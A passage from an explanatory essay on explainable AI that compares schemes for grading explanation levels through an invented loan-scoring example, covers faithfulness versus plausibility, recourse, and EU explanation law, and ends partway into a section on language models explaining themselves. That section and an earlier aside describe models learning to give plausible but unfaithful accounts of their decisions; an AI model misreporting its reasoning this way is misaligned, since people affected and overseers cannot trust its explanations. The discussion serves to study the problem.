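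Keenan and Sokol offer this as a structure for the cultural level, which Dazeley and colleagues illustrate mostly with traffic and manners. It gives a designer more to work with, because the designer can study the procedures of a hospital or a court before building an explainer for it. Keenan and Sokol credit machines with less than Dazeley and colleagues do. They hold that computers do not understand their own operations, and that an explainer can simulate communication but can't take part in it. They also hold that each case has no one true explanation, only a range of possible selections, which is hard to reconcile with the hope for a truthful meta-explanation.

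They define the levels in two ways. In the body of the paper, the levels describe the agent that made the decision, as they do for Dazeley and colleagues. In an appendix, they describe the explainer. A zero-order explainer reacts automatically to the decision system and analyses its output, and a first-order explainer relates that analysis to the aim it is meant to serve. A second-order explainer anticipates what its audience expects, and an Nth-order explainer considers the norms of the culture around it.

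The two versions can place the same explanation at different levels. In the loan example, suppose the software that explains the lender's decisions predicts that the applicant will mainly want to know what to change, so it reports that a debt-to-income ratio of 20% would have been enough for approval. The explanation is zero-order if the levels describe the decision, because the scoring formula only reacted to its inputs. It is second-order if they describe the explainer, which used a model of the applicant to choose its words. In the crash case, "second-order" could mean that the car had a model of the pedestrian or that the explaining software had a model of the accident investigator. A claim that a system gives second-order explanations is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the decision-maker or the explainer had a model of another person.

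## Other ways to grade explanations, and whether higher means better

Dazeley and colleagues grade an explanation by the system's goals and its models of other people that went into a decision. Other researchers grade by what the explaining software can do, what the user can work out afterwards, what each audience needs, or which question the explanation answers. These schemes often give conflicting grades, and the easiest way to see why is to grade one system under all of them.

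Suppose the invented lender adds a website chatbot that tells applicants whether they got the loan. If an applicant asks a "what if" question, the chatbot reruns the scoring formula with the new figures and replies "approved" or "refused", without showing the score. The refused applicant from the earlier example (income 40,000, debt ratio 35%, two missed payments) asks about a debt ratio of 25%. The formula gives 8 − 2.5 − 3 = 2.5, so the answer is still "refused". At 20% the answer changes to "approved". Every applicant gets the same kind of reply, whatever they already understand about credit.

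### By what the explaining system can do

Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, compare their scale to the levels of driving automation. Each level above 0 adds a feature to the explaining system:

- Level 0 offers no explanation, so the user has to accept or reject the output as it stands.
- Level 1 offers one type of explanation, such as a heat map that marks which parts of an image counted most towards its classification.
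- Level 2 adds another type, such as a sentence alongside the heat map, for people who can't make sense of the first.
- Level 3 adds a model of what the explainee knows. A therapist would get the medical detail behind a recommended treatment, and the patient would get a lay version.
- Level 4 adds conversation, so the explainee can ask follow-up questions and the system can adapt its answers.

Their example of the top level is the physicist Richard Feynman. When a BBC reporter asked him in 1983 why magnets repel each other, he argued that a proper answer would depend on what the reporter already knew, and that any answer could raise new questions.

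Atakishiyev and colleagues put SHAP at level 1, along with the popular methods LIME and Grad-CAM. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes small changes to an input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simpler model to them. Grad-CAM traces an image classification back through the network to find the pixels that contributed most. The three methods differ a lot in their mathematics, but they get the same grade because each gives a single type of explanation. In 2020 the team knew of no work at levels 3 and 4. Chatbots built on large language models have since come into wide use, and conversation is now fairly easy to add.

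The loan chatbot is hard to place on this scale. It is interactive, which is the defining feature of level 4, but it gives only one type of explanation and has no model of the applicant. If each level requires everything below it, the chatbot is at level 1. Yet Atakishiyev and colleagues also write that a dialogue system that can process "what if" questions achieves a higher level of explanation.

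### By what the user can work out

Researchers who study pilots and other operators of complex machines use the term "situation awareness" for a person's understanding of what is going on. Mica Endsley divided it into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) turns these into three levels of explanation. Level 1 covers what an AI system did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs. Level 2 covers why it did so and how this relates to its goals. Level 3 covers what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, and what would have to change for a different outcome.

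LIME is at level 2 here because it helps to answer a "why" question. The loan chatbot reaches level 3 but provides only half of what that level can include. Sanneman and Shah distinguish forward simulation, in which the user changes an input and sees the result, from backward reasoning, in which the user starts from a desired result and finds the input needed to get it. The chatbot offers only forward simulation, so an applicant who wants a particular result has to keep guessing which input would produce it.

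The same content can get different grades depending on how people would use it. If a robot shows the plan it is carrying out, the plan is level 3, because people can use it to predict what the robot will do next. If a planning program prints the same plan as its result, the plan is level 1, because it is just the program's output.

Research on self-driving cars divides explanations into similar levels. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) adapts the three levels to driving and links the third to what a car would do if the scene changed in a certain way. *Explainability in Automated Driving* proposes a spatial level for where the car's system attends, a semantic level for what it recognises there, and a cognitive level for why that matters.

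Sanneman and Shah recommend starting from the person's task. A designer lists the decisions the person has to make and the information each decision requires, then tests whether people have that information. In the test Sanneman and Shah favour, the experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments and asks people about the situation. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* describes a test of this kind with 100 people, based on replays of real driving in Las Vegas.

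The loan chatbot could do badly on a similar test. Suppose the applicant asks about an income of 45,000, which would score 2.5, and then, separately, about a ratio of 30%, which would score 2. The chatbot answers "refused" both times. The tester stops the session and asks the applicant what would happen with both changes. The right answer is approval, since 9 − 3 − 3 = 3, but after two refusals most people would probably guess a third. The chatbot has given level 3 explanations, and the applicant still can't predict what the lender will do. Sanneman and Shah allow for this because they treat good explanations as supporting situation awareness, not as the same thing.

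Another scheme based on the user came out of the DARPA programme. *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* (Klein, Hoffman and Mueller, 2021) describes a way to assess how well a system helps users explain it to themselves. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (Hoffman, Klein and colleagues, 2023) presents a refined version with seven levels. The loan examples here are invented.

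| Level | What the user gets | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Features the system looked at | "We considered your income, debts and missed payments." |
| 2 | Cases it got right | Approved applicants who repaid |
| 3 | Cases it got wrong | Approved applicants who defaulted |
| 4 | The reasoning or rules behind its decisions | The scoring formula |
| 5 | A diagnosis of its failures | "It counts every missed payment, including those caused by bank errors." |
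| 6 | A way to explore how changes affect the output | The "what if" chatbot |
| 7 | Adaptation on both sides | The applicant reports that a reply was no help, and later replies improve |

Level 3 is above level 2 because a failure can disprove a user's theory of how the system works, whereas successes may fit several theories. A system doesn't have to pass through every level, and its score is the level of its highest feature.

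Three researchers applied the scorecard to 34 XAI systems. A program that generated counterfactuals for refused loans scored 6, and a set of rules for approving loans scored 4. A fraud detection tool that used LIME and SHAP scored 1. Counting the systems at each level gives nine at level 1, twelve at level 6, two at level 7 and none at level 5.

These scores involve a good deal of judgement. The first two raters initially agreed on only about half of the systems, and the team revised its definitions before everyone reached agreement. Even in the final list, two entries both describe an image search system that shows saliency maps and lets users mark which results are correct, but one has a score of 6 and the other a 7.

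### By what each audience needs

*IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), published by the engineering association IEEE, is meant to define levels of transparency that an assessor can measure and test. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft standard, which has a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

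For a robot's users, level 1 is a manual that describes how the robot will behave in different circumstances, and level 2 is an interactive version of that manual. Level 3 requires a "why did you just do that?" function, and level 4 requires a "what would you do if…?" function. The draft leaves level 5 undefined. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer can provide the interactive version without the manual.

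The levels for accident investigators cover what records are kept, and each level includes the ones below it. They start with a recording of the robot's surroundings, then add a dated log of its sensor readings, commands and movements. Level 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions in a standard format, level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log.

The draft covers software such as chatbots and loan recommendation systems as well as robots. The loan chatbot would get level 4 for users but might get level 0 for accident investigators, because its description doesn't mention a log. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for even one audience, so Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to say only that a system is "compliant". They want assessors to report a level for each audience, with evidence.

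An assessor checks whether the required feature is present, which makes the levels testable but reveals little about the feature's quality. Two lenders could both have a "what if" function, but one might accept any combination of changes and the other only a new income. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) argue that existing standards are too high-level and don't adequately specify requirements for explainability, a gap they developed their scoresheet to fill.

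### By the question an explanation answers

The vision scientist David Marr held that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels. The computational level covers what the system does and why that suits its environment. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes to do this, and the implementational level covers where in the physical machinery those steps take place. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) applies these levels to AI and matches each level's questions to the people who ask them.

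Zednik's main example is also a loan system. A bank teller needs to know what to enter, including whether a date of birth starts with the day or the year, and what comes out. The employee who decides on the loan must know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high financial risk. A regulator may want to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. If it has, an engineer needs to know how the system represents that association in order to remove it.

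In this scheme, answering a why-question means relating the system's behaviour to something in the world outside it. Zednik retells a well-known and probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks came from sunny days and all those of enemy tanks from cloudy days, so the network sorted them correctly because of the weather. An accurate description of its inputs and outputs on those photographs would have missed this.

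Explaining how a system works requires looking inside it. Zednik describes a study in which Hupkes and colleagues examined neural networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could solve each bracket as it closes, or drop the brackets and keep a running total of 5 − 2 + 3 − 7. Just after reading the 3, a network using the first method should hold the value −1, and one using the second should hold 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained other networks to extract such values from the first networks' internal activity, and the results fit the running total better.

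Where-questions mostly concern engineers, but a loan applicant might ask one to find out which country's privacy laws protect the data.

Marr's levels are not a ranking. Zednik regards many kinds of explanation as equally legitimate, though not equally useful to every person. The loan chatbot gives detailed answers at the computational level about what the lender's formula does, but it only partly answers why-questions. An applicant learns that a lower debt ratio would have led to approval, but not whether people with lower ratios repay more often.

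A few schemes grade explanations by rungs of causal reasoning. *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Neto, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) sorts 81 papers on biometrics, such as face recognition, on its own "xAI Ladder". The best-known causal ladder is Judea Pearl's, with rungs for association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if someone changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). The chatbot's answers are counterfactuals about the formula, so they are on Pearl's top rung. They are less reliable as advice because, like the earlier counterfactuals, they hold the debt ratio fixed when income rises.

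### The loan chatbot under every scheme

| Basis for grading | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system's goals and its model of other people | Reactive, the lowest | The formula only reacts to its inputs |
| Features of the explaining system | 1 or 4, out of 4 | It is interactive but has one type of explanation and no model of the applicant |
| The user's situation awareness | 3 out of 3 | It shows what the lender would decide in other cases |
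| Scorecard for self-explaining | 6 out of 7 | The applicant can change inputs and see the effect |
| Draft IEEE standard, for users | 4, the highest defined | It has a "what if" function |
| Draft IEEE standard, for accident investigators | 0, unless it keeps a log | Investigators need records |
| Marr's levels | Computational, with no rank | It describes what the formula does |
| Pearl's causal ladder | 3 out of 3, for the formula only | It answers counterfactual questions |

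The applicant's own explanation gets its lowest grade from the only scheme based on how the lender made the decision. Improving the chatbot could not raise that grade, because the formula behind the chatbot would stay the same. The three schemes based on what a user can do with an explanation all put "what if" answers at or near the top, because these help the user predict the system.

The split grade of 1 or 4, by contrast, depends on whether a system can skip levels. The scorecard and the IEEE levels for users explicitly allow this, but Atakishiyev and colleagues describe features that accumulate and don't say how to grade a system that has the last one without the others.

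Level numbers mean different things in different schemes. "Level 4" can mean a conversation, a set of decision rules, a "what if" function or a log of reasons. A company that advertises level 4 explanations tells readers very little unless it also names the scheme and, for the IEEE standard, the audience.

### Whether a higher level is a better one

Atakishiyev and colleagues write that evaluation could confirm explanations at a higher level as "better", but they also warn readers not to infer that a system is better with a dialogue component than without one. Both statements make sense if the levels are a checklist of features that may turn out to be useful, though readers will naturally take numbered levels as a ranking. The checklist also omits accuracy. Atakishiyev and colleagues call a factually wrong explanation obviously inappropriate, yet a chatbot that invented a fluent reason for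 each refusal could have every feature of level 4.

The scorecard has a similar problem with simple models. If the lender published its scoring formula, that would be a level 4 explanation, two levels below the chatbot. But anyone who can do the arithmetic could use the formula to answer any question they might ask the chatbot. They would also see that an income of 45,000 and a ratio of 30% are enough together, which the chatbot's two refusals hid. For this lender, the formula is more useful, at least to applicants who are comfortable with one. For a large neural network, the chatbot would be much more useful, since nobody could work through the network by hand. Hoffman and colleagues say that their levels do not simply run from weaker to better, and that a system at level 6 is not twice as explanatory as one at level 3.

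More information can also make an explanation worse. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, give the example of a planetary rover that returns to its lander before sampling a rock, when the operator expected it to go straight to the rock. Researchers call the expected alternative the foil. Sreedharan and colleagues define an explanation as a set of facts that shows the operator why the foil would fail. The operator may be unaware of four facts, three about battery levels and one about storage. All four together would explain the rover's behavior, but so would just one of them, that sampling requires a battery above 75%. Sreedharan and colleagues look for the simplest explanation that works, because unnecessary details could overwhelm and confuse the operator.

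The right level of explanation also depends on what could go wrong. Winfield and colleagues imagine a company designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The company decides that users don't need the "why" and "what if" functions, because the robot has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds, but it still wants level 3 for accident investigators. In another example, a talking teddy bear's explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it, so a higher level could do harm.

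A system can reach a high level and still leave out something important. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, judges explanations by whether they help build a shared mental model, a common understanding of the work. A system should explain its task, its limitations and who is responsible for what. In one of the review's examples, a system flags an unusual reading and adds that it is known to be over-sensitive to noise in that type of data. The loan chatbot scores 6 out of 7 on the scorecard, but it doesn't tell applicants how often the formula is wrong or who can correct a mistaken record.

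Some evidence favours higher levels. Sanneman and Shah cite experiments by Chen and colleagues on interfaces with successive levels of transparency, which show an agent's actions, then its reasoning, then its predicted outcomes. The results suggested that people understood and predicted the agent better at higher levels. These levels add information directly relevant to the test questions, so the finding may not extend to schemes whose levels depend on features such as dialogue.

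Kumar and Edan (2025), in *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, built their levels from two separate properties, detail (low or high) and justification (present or absent), which gives four combinations. Their robot arm sorted cubes onto shelves, and the researchers planted two problems for users to fix: a cube with an unknown code and a cube out of the robot's reach. The robot first reported only "Error occurred". It gave more detail if the user asked what the error was, and a justification if the user asked why it had happened.

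The experiment compared two versions of this dialogue, which differed in the answer to "why". Five of the ten participants resolved the error when the justification had little detail, and eight of ten did when it had full detail. That is a small difference for so few people. If the versions were equally good and each had a separate group of ten, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in three. The study also did not compare the four levels with each other, so it can't show whether people would have done just as well with the full explanation from the start.

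Its design does show why explanations are hard to rank on a single scale. Kumar and Edan call detail without justification "medium 1" and justification without detail "medium 2", and neither is clearly higher. A user who doesn't know which cube is causing trouble needs the detail, while a user who can see the cube but not what is wrong with it needs the justification.

Hoffman and colleagues leave open whether explanations at higher levels give users richer mental models or affect their trust. They suggest that researchers vary the level in experiments to find out. They began their review with 165 reports on XAI, of which only 11 presented methods and results from experiments with human participants.

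## Explaining the mechanism and giving a usable justification

Suppose a loan officer turns down an applicant because of the applicant's accent, without opening the payment record. The refusal letter cites two missed payments. The applicant did miss them, and they are a fair reason to refuse, so the letter justifies the decision but gives a false account of what caused it.

Most of the grading schemes would miss this because they are based on an explanation's form or on what people can do with it. Catching it requires distinguishing mechanism explanations from justifications. A mechanism explanation describes the computation that produced an output, and can be accurate even when the output is indefensible. A justification gives reasons for the output in terms the explainee can assess or act on. Those reasons can be sound even if none of them influenced the output.

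### Acting for a reason and having one

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, for which someone acted, from normative reasons, which favour the act. Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that people can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. On his account, a person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action. The payment record gave the officer a reason to refuse, but that reason did not cause the refusal.

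Some explanations of an action cite something that the person never weighed. In the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Maria Alvarez gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona for the reason, as he sees it, that she has been unfaithful. His jealousy also explains the killing, but he doesn't treat it as a reason to kill her. A scoring formula is a bit like the jealousy, because it explains the refusal even though nobody weighed it as a reason. If an applicant asks for "the system's reason", the lender could answer with the calculation or with its own grounds for using it, but the formula contains only the calculation.

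William Swartout ran into this gap while working on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program reduced the dose if the patient's blood calcium was high. It could report this step but couldn't explain why it was right, because the programmers had used the medical reason to write the code but hadn't included it in the program. In *XPLAIN* (1983), Swartout compared this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing why the baking powder is there. He stored the medical knowledge separately and had a second program use it to write the advice program, keeping a record of how it derived each step. The new system could explain that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more likely to fire on its own, which can lead to a fatal rhythm.

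The invented lender's formula needs the same kind of support. It subtracts 1.5 points for each missed payment, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But whether 1.5 is a reasonable penalty depends on how often people with missed payments fail to repay, which more detail about the calculation wouldn't show.

The field's vocabulary blurs the distinction. Atakishiyev and colleagues call a model interpretable if a person can read it and analyse its parts, and explainable if it can give reasons for a particular prediction. They complain that much of what researchers call explanation is closer to debugging. They argue that a map of the pixels that influenced an image classifier may help a researcher fix the classifier but is little help to a lay person who wants to understand a mistake.

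### Faithfulness and plausibility

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg separated two standards for judging explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language-processing models. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces the people who read it. Here are four possible explanations of the loan refusal:

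| | Convincing to the applicant | Not convincing to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "With a debt-to-income ratio of 20%, we would have approved you." | "2 × 4 − 0.1 × 35 − 1.5 × 2 = 1.5, which is below 3." |
| Unfaithful | "You have changed jobs too often." | "Your application number was too high." |

The formula has no term for job history. An applicant who believes the story about changing jobs might stay in a bad job for two years, apply again with the same income, debts and payment record, and get the same refusal. The nonsense explanation about the application number is just as false but probably does less harm, because hardly anyone would act on it. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful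 one may be the worst case.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers shouldn't measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right. They also reject measuring it by whether the explanation helps people do a task better. A program could write sensible-sounding reasons when a model is confident and gibberish when it is unsure. Users would learn to distrust the predictions that come with gibberish, and their decisions would improve, even if all the sensible reasons were made up.

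A better test for the loan is to change what the explanation mentions and see whether the score changes. Rerunning the application with a steady job history leaves the score at 1.5, so the explanation about changing jobs is false. Researchers run similar tests on language models' explanations of their own behavior. Nearly all explanations of a large model simplify, so few would pass perfectly. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is instead of simply passing or failing it.

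The counterfactual about the debt ratio does well on both standards and gives the applicant something to act on, but it isn't a full justification because it doesn't support the refusal. To justify the decision, the lender would also have to explain why a score below 3 is a good reason to refuse, for example by pointing out that a large share of past borrowers with such scores didn't repay.

### A true answer that nobody can act on

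The counterfactual about having one fewer missed payment is also faithful and convincing, but it gives the applicant no recourse, because they can't undo a missed payment. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) defines recourse as a person's ability to get a different result from a fixed model by changing inputs they control.

Counterfactuals can all be true and still give an applicant little practical recourse. If the applicant had missed five payments, the score would be −3, and clearing every debt would raise it only to 0.5. An income of 70,000 would be enough, but that is little help to someone who earns 40,000.

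The missed-payment answer can still help someone contest the refusal. If one of the two missed payments was the bank's own error, as in the earlier example, correcting the record is enough to get the loan. An applicant who had heard only about the debt ratio might spend a year paying off debts without checking the record. Explanations that cite traits nobody can change can also help someone contest a refusal. "You would have been approved if you were ten years younger" gives the applicant nothing they can change, but it may be the most important thing they could learn, because it could be grounds for a discrimination complaint.

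A lender that doesn't know how the applicant will use the answer could therefore give two counterfactuals, one about something they can change and one about something they can check.

### The case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues against using a model that nobody can follow and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model agrees with the original on 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong for one case in ten, and the person reading it can't tell which. If it agrees on every case, the lender could use the simpler model instead.

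Rudin argues that complex models are not generally more accurate on data with meaningful features, such as income or number of past arrests, although accuracy is the usual defence of them. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. It can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information, and its formula is secret. A program called CORELS learned a much shorter set of rules from data on defendants in Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is an 18- to 20-year-old man, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise they predict no arrest. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS.

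Rudin also argues more generally that, for many datasets, many different models predict about equally well. A large set of good models probably contains at least one that people can understand, and it is worth looking for. Rudin suspects that companies often don't look because a secret model is easier to sell.

This argument is strong for loans and criminal records but weaker for photographs and free text, where a single pixel or letter means very little. Rudin accepts that interpretable models are harder to build for such data. People may also misuse an interpretable model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's workings predicted its output better, but seeing the workings made people worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently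 because they had too much information.

A readable model doesn't justify its decisions either. The CORELS rules show exactly how a 19-year-old man is classed as a risk, but they give no reason to think it is fair to treat him that way. They do let his lawyer object to the use of age and sex, which would be much harder if the rule were hidden. Even so, the readable credit model described earlier, which Rudin helped design, came with optional summaries for individual applicants, so its designers evidently didn't think the mechanism was enough for everyone.

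In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues take a harder line than Rudin, accusing XAI researchers of redefining "explanation" to suit systems that can't give one. They quote Babic and colleagues, who warned in an article on health care that rationales generated after the fact are "not necessarily the actual reasons behind those predictions". Nirenburg and colleagues instead propose a hybrid system that reasons with explicit concepts and plans, and uses machine learning for perception and movement.

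In their demonstration, a man asks two simulated robots to find his lost keys in his flat. Display panels show how each robot interpreted the request and what is on its agenda. The lead robot asks what the keys look like and where he last saw them, and the panels show that it asks because its search plan requires those two facts. When it finds the keys, it reports their position differently to the other robot and to the man, because robots in this system use compass directions and most people prefer to hear "behind the couch". The mechanism and the usable answer come from the same reasoning here, as Swartout wanted.

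The panels don't cover how the robots move or search a room, because learned components control that. Nirenburg and colleagues think this is acceptable because nobody needs a robot to explain how it keeps its balance. One simulated search for keys is far too little evidence for their broader claim that generative AI is and will remain unexplainable.

### The case for leaving the model closed

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Rudin. A lender can compute a counterfactual for any model by trying different inputs, so it can keep the model secret and still tell the applicant something true. The applicant doesn't need to understand the mathematics, and other customers' data stays private. This works well for the ordinary applicant, because a 20% debt ratio is much easier to deal with than a neural network.

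But the lender chooses which counterfactual to give, so it can leave out a factor that affected the decision. Suppose it quietly adds a one-point penalty for applicants from a certain neighbourhood. The applicant's score falls to 0.5, and the lender can truthfully report that a debt ratio of 10% would have been enough. That statement doesn't reveal the penalty, without which a ratio of 20% would have been enough. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that although a counterfactual that mentions race is evidence that race affected the decision, one that leaves it out doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

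Rudin's readable model would let anyone who inspected it see the neighbourhood penalty. The lender could also keep its model closed to applicants but open it to a regulator, who would check for problems like this on applicants' behalf. Counterfactuals help applicants decide what to do next, but they are a poor way to find out whether the lender is cheating. The case for keeping the model closed is therefore convincing only if someone else can check it.

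### Whether people meet the standard themselves

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2018), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argue that algorithms should have to meet a standard similar to the one for people, and that demanding an explanation of their inner workings sets a higher one. They point out that nobody asks a judge to explain a ruling in terms of neurons. People explain their decisions in terms of what they believed and wanted, and others generally accept this. Some of the most serious human decisions, such as jury verdicts, come with no reasons at all.

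Psychology gives this argument some further support, because the reasons people give aren't always faithful. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. Many human explanations would fail a standard of perfect faithfulness.

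Jocelyn Maclure replies in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021) that the comparison looks at individual minds and ignores the institutions around them. A judge's stated reasons may not be what led to the decision, but they still have to withstand public scrutiny, because another court can review them, lawyers can challenge them, and later judges may have to follow them. Juries don't give reasons, but they work under a judge's instructions and the losing side can often appeal.

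Generated text does not, by default, commit anyone to the reasons it gives. A loan officer who tells an applicant that two missed payments were decisive is committed to that reason. If the next applicant with two missed payments gets a loan, it is fair to ask what was different, and a manager can discipline the officer if the explanation was a lie. The same explanation from a chatbot creates no such commitment unless the bank accepts responsibility for it.

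Zerilli and colleagues make a good case that describing the network's internals to an ordinary applicant is too much to ask as a general rule, and usually the wrong thing to ask for. But a fluent paragraph isn't necessarily enough. People accept loose reasons from other people partly because someone is accountable for them. A bank that wants the same tolerance for its software would have to sign the letter explaining the decision, keep a record that lets others check the explanation, and treat the next applicant consistently.

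### What the EU's highest court requires

European courts have had to decide what information a refused customer can demand. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, recounts a case in Austria where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit rating by Dun & Bradstreet. A Vienna court took the view that the customer should receive, among other things, the data behind the rating and the mathematical formula.

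The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in Case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025 that an explanation under this right must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

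The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. It can do this, for example, by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, which closely resembles a counterfactual.

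In the table's terms, the Court rejected the formula because it was unusable. The words "actually applied" also rule out the invented story about changing jobs, however convincing it is. The ruling is about complex formulas, so the lender's three-term sum might just pass if the letter explained each term. Publishing the weights of a large neural network would clearly fail.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. CDBF explains that a trade secret can still be disclosed to the data protection authority or the court, which must then weigh the interests on both sides. A company may therefore be able to withhold its formula from the customer, but not from the authority or the court. This partly addresses the worry about a hidden neighbourhood penalty.

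Other countries require different kinds of explanation. US lenders must give refused applicants the specific principal reasons, and can't just say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score. They don't have to describe how or why each factor counted. French public bodies must, on request, disclose an algorithm's parameters and, where appropriate, the weights applied to the person's case, which is closer to explaining the mechanism.

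### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk, European Commission). It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

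Annex III of the Act lists the systems. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion written for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) point out that the list includes credit scoring but not systems for detecting financial fraud. They read Article 86 as somewhat broader than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. If a loan officer seriously reviews each case with the help of a score, the GDPR rule may not apply, but Article 86 could, as long as the score was capable of substantially influencing the result.

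Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*), but a refused loan applicant probably can't rely on it yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It did not change Article 86 or the general starting date, but it postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties that come with this status, until 2 December 2027.

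Another amended provision makes it difficult for an applicant to argue that the postponement makes no difference on the grounds that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III and the list already exists. For high-risk systems on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act will apply to operators only if the design changes significantly from that date. Every credit-scoring system in use in December 2026 falls into this group. A lender that leaves an old system unchanged might stay outside Article 86 even after December 2027, although public authorities have to comply by August 2030. This conclusion combines several provisions, none of which mentions Article 86 by name, so a court could read them differently.

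In the meantime, the GDPR right remains available. It will probably stay the more important one for fully automated refusals, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC interprets this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply whenever the GDPR right to an explanation does. AlgoSoc also expects the GDPR right to limit the practical effect of Article 86.

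"Main elements of the decision" is vague enough to cover a list of factors, a counterfactual or a short account of the lender's policy. BEUC wants official guidelines so that the explanation helps people recognise breaches of the Act, such as a lack of human oversight or the use of biased data. An applicant who learned only that a debt ratio of 20% would have been enough could act on that, but could not tell whether anyone at the bank had checked the system.

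## When a language model explains itself

A bank could use a large language model to read the application, make the decision and write the letter explaining it. MYCIN also explained its own decisions, but by printing the rules it had just used. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes everything else, by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. That process doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches the computation behind the decision.

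A language model can explain its answer before or after giving it. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. The model processes this text when generating the answer, so the chain of thought can influence the answer. An explanation written afterwards can't have influenced the answer, but it may still correctly describe how the model reached it.

Training favours explanations that sound right. Models first learn from a huge amount of human writing, which is full of explanations of how people do things. Developers then usually adjust the models using ratings of their replies. Someone who rates a refusal letter can judge whether it is clear and reasonable but can't see the computation that led to the refusal. If raters prefer a tidy false explanation to a clumsy true one, the model learns to write the tidy one. Ratings therefore directly reward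 plausibility, and they improve faithfulness only when the more plausible explanation is also the more faithful one.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers without writing any working. They trained a more readable network to imitate parts of Claude. Its units, which they call features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as "ends in 9". They then drew a graph of how the features influenced each other on the way to the answer. For 36 + 59, the graph had two paths running in parallel:

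- A rough path estimated the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92.
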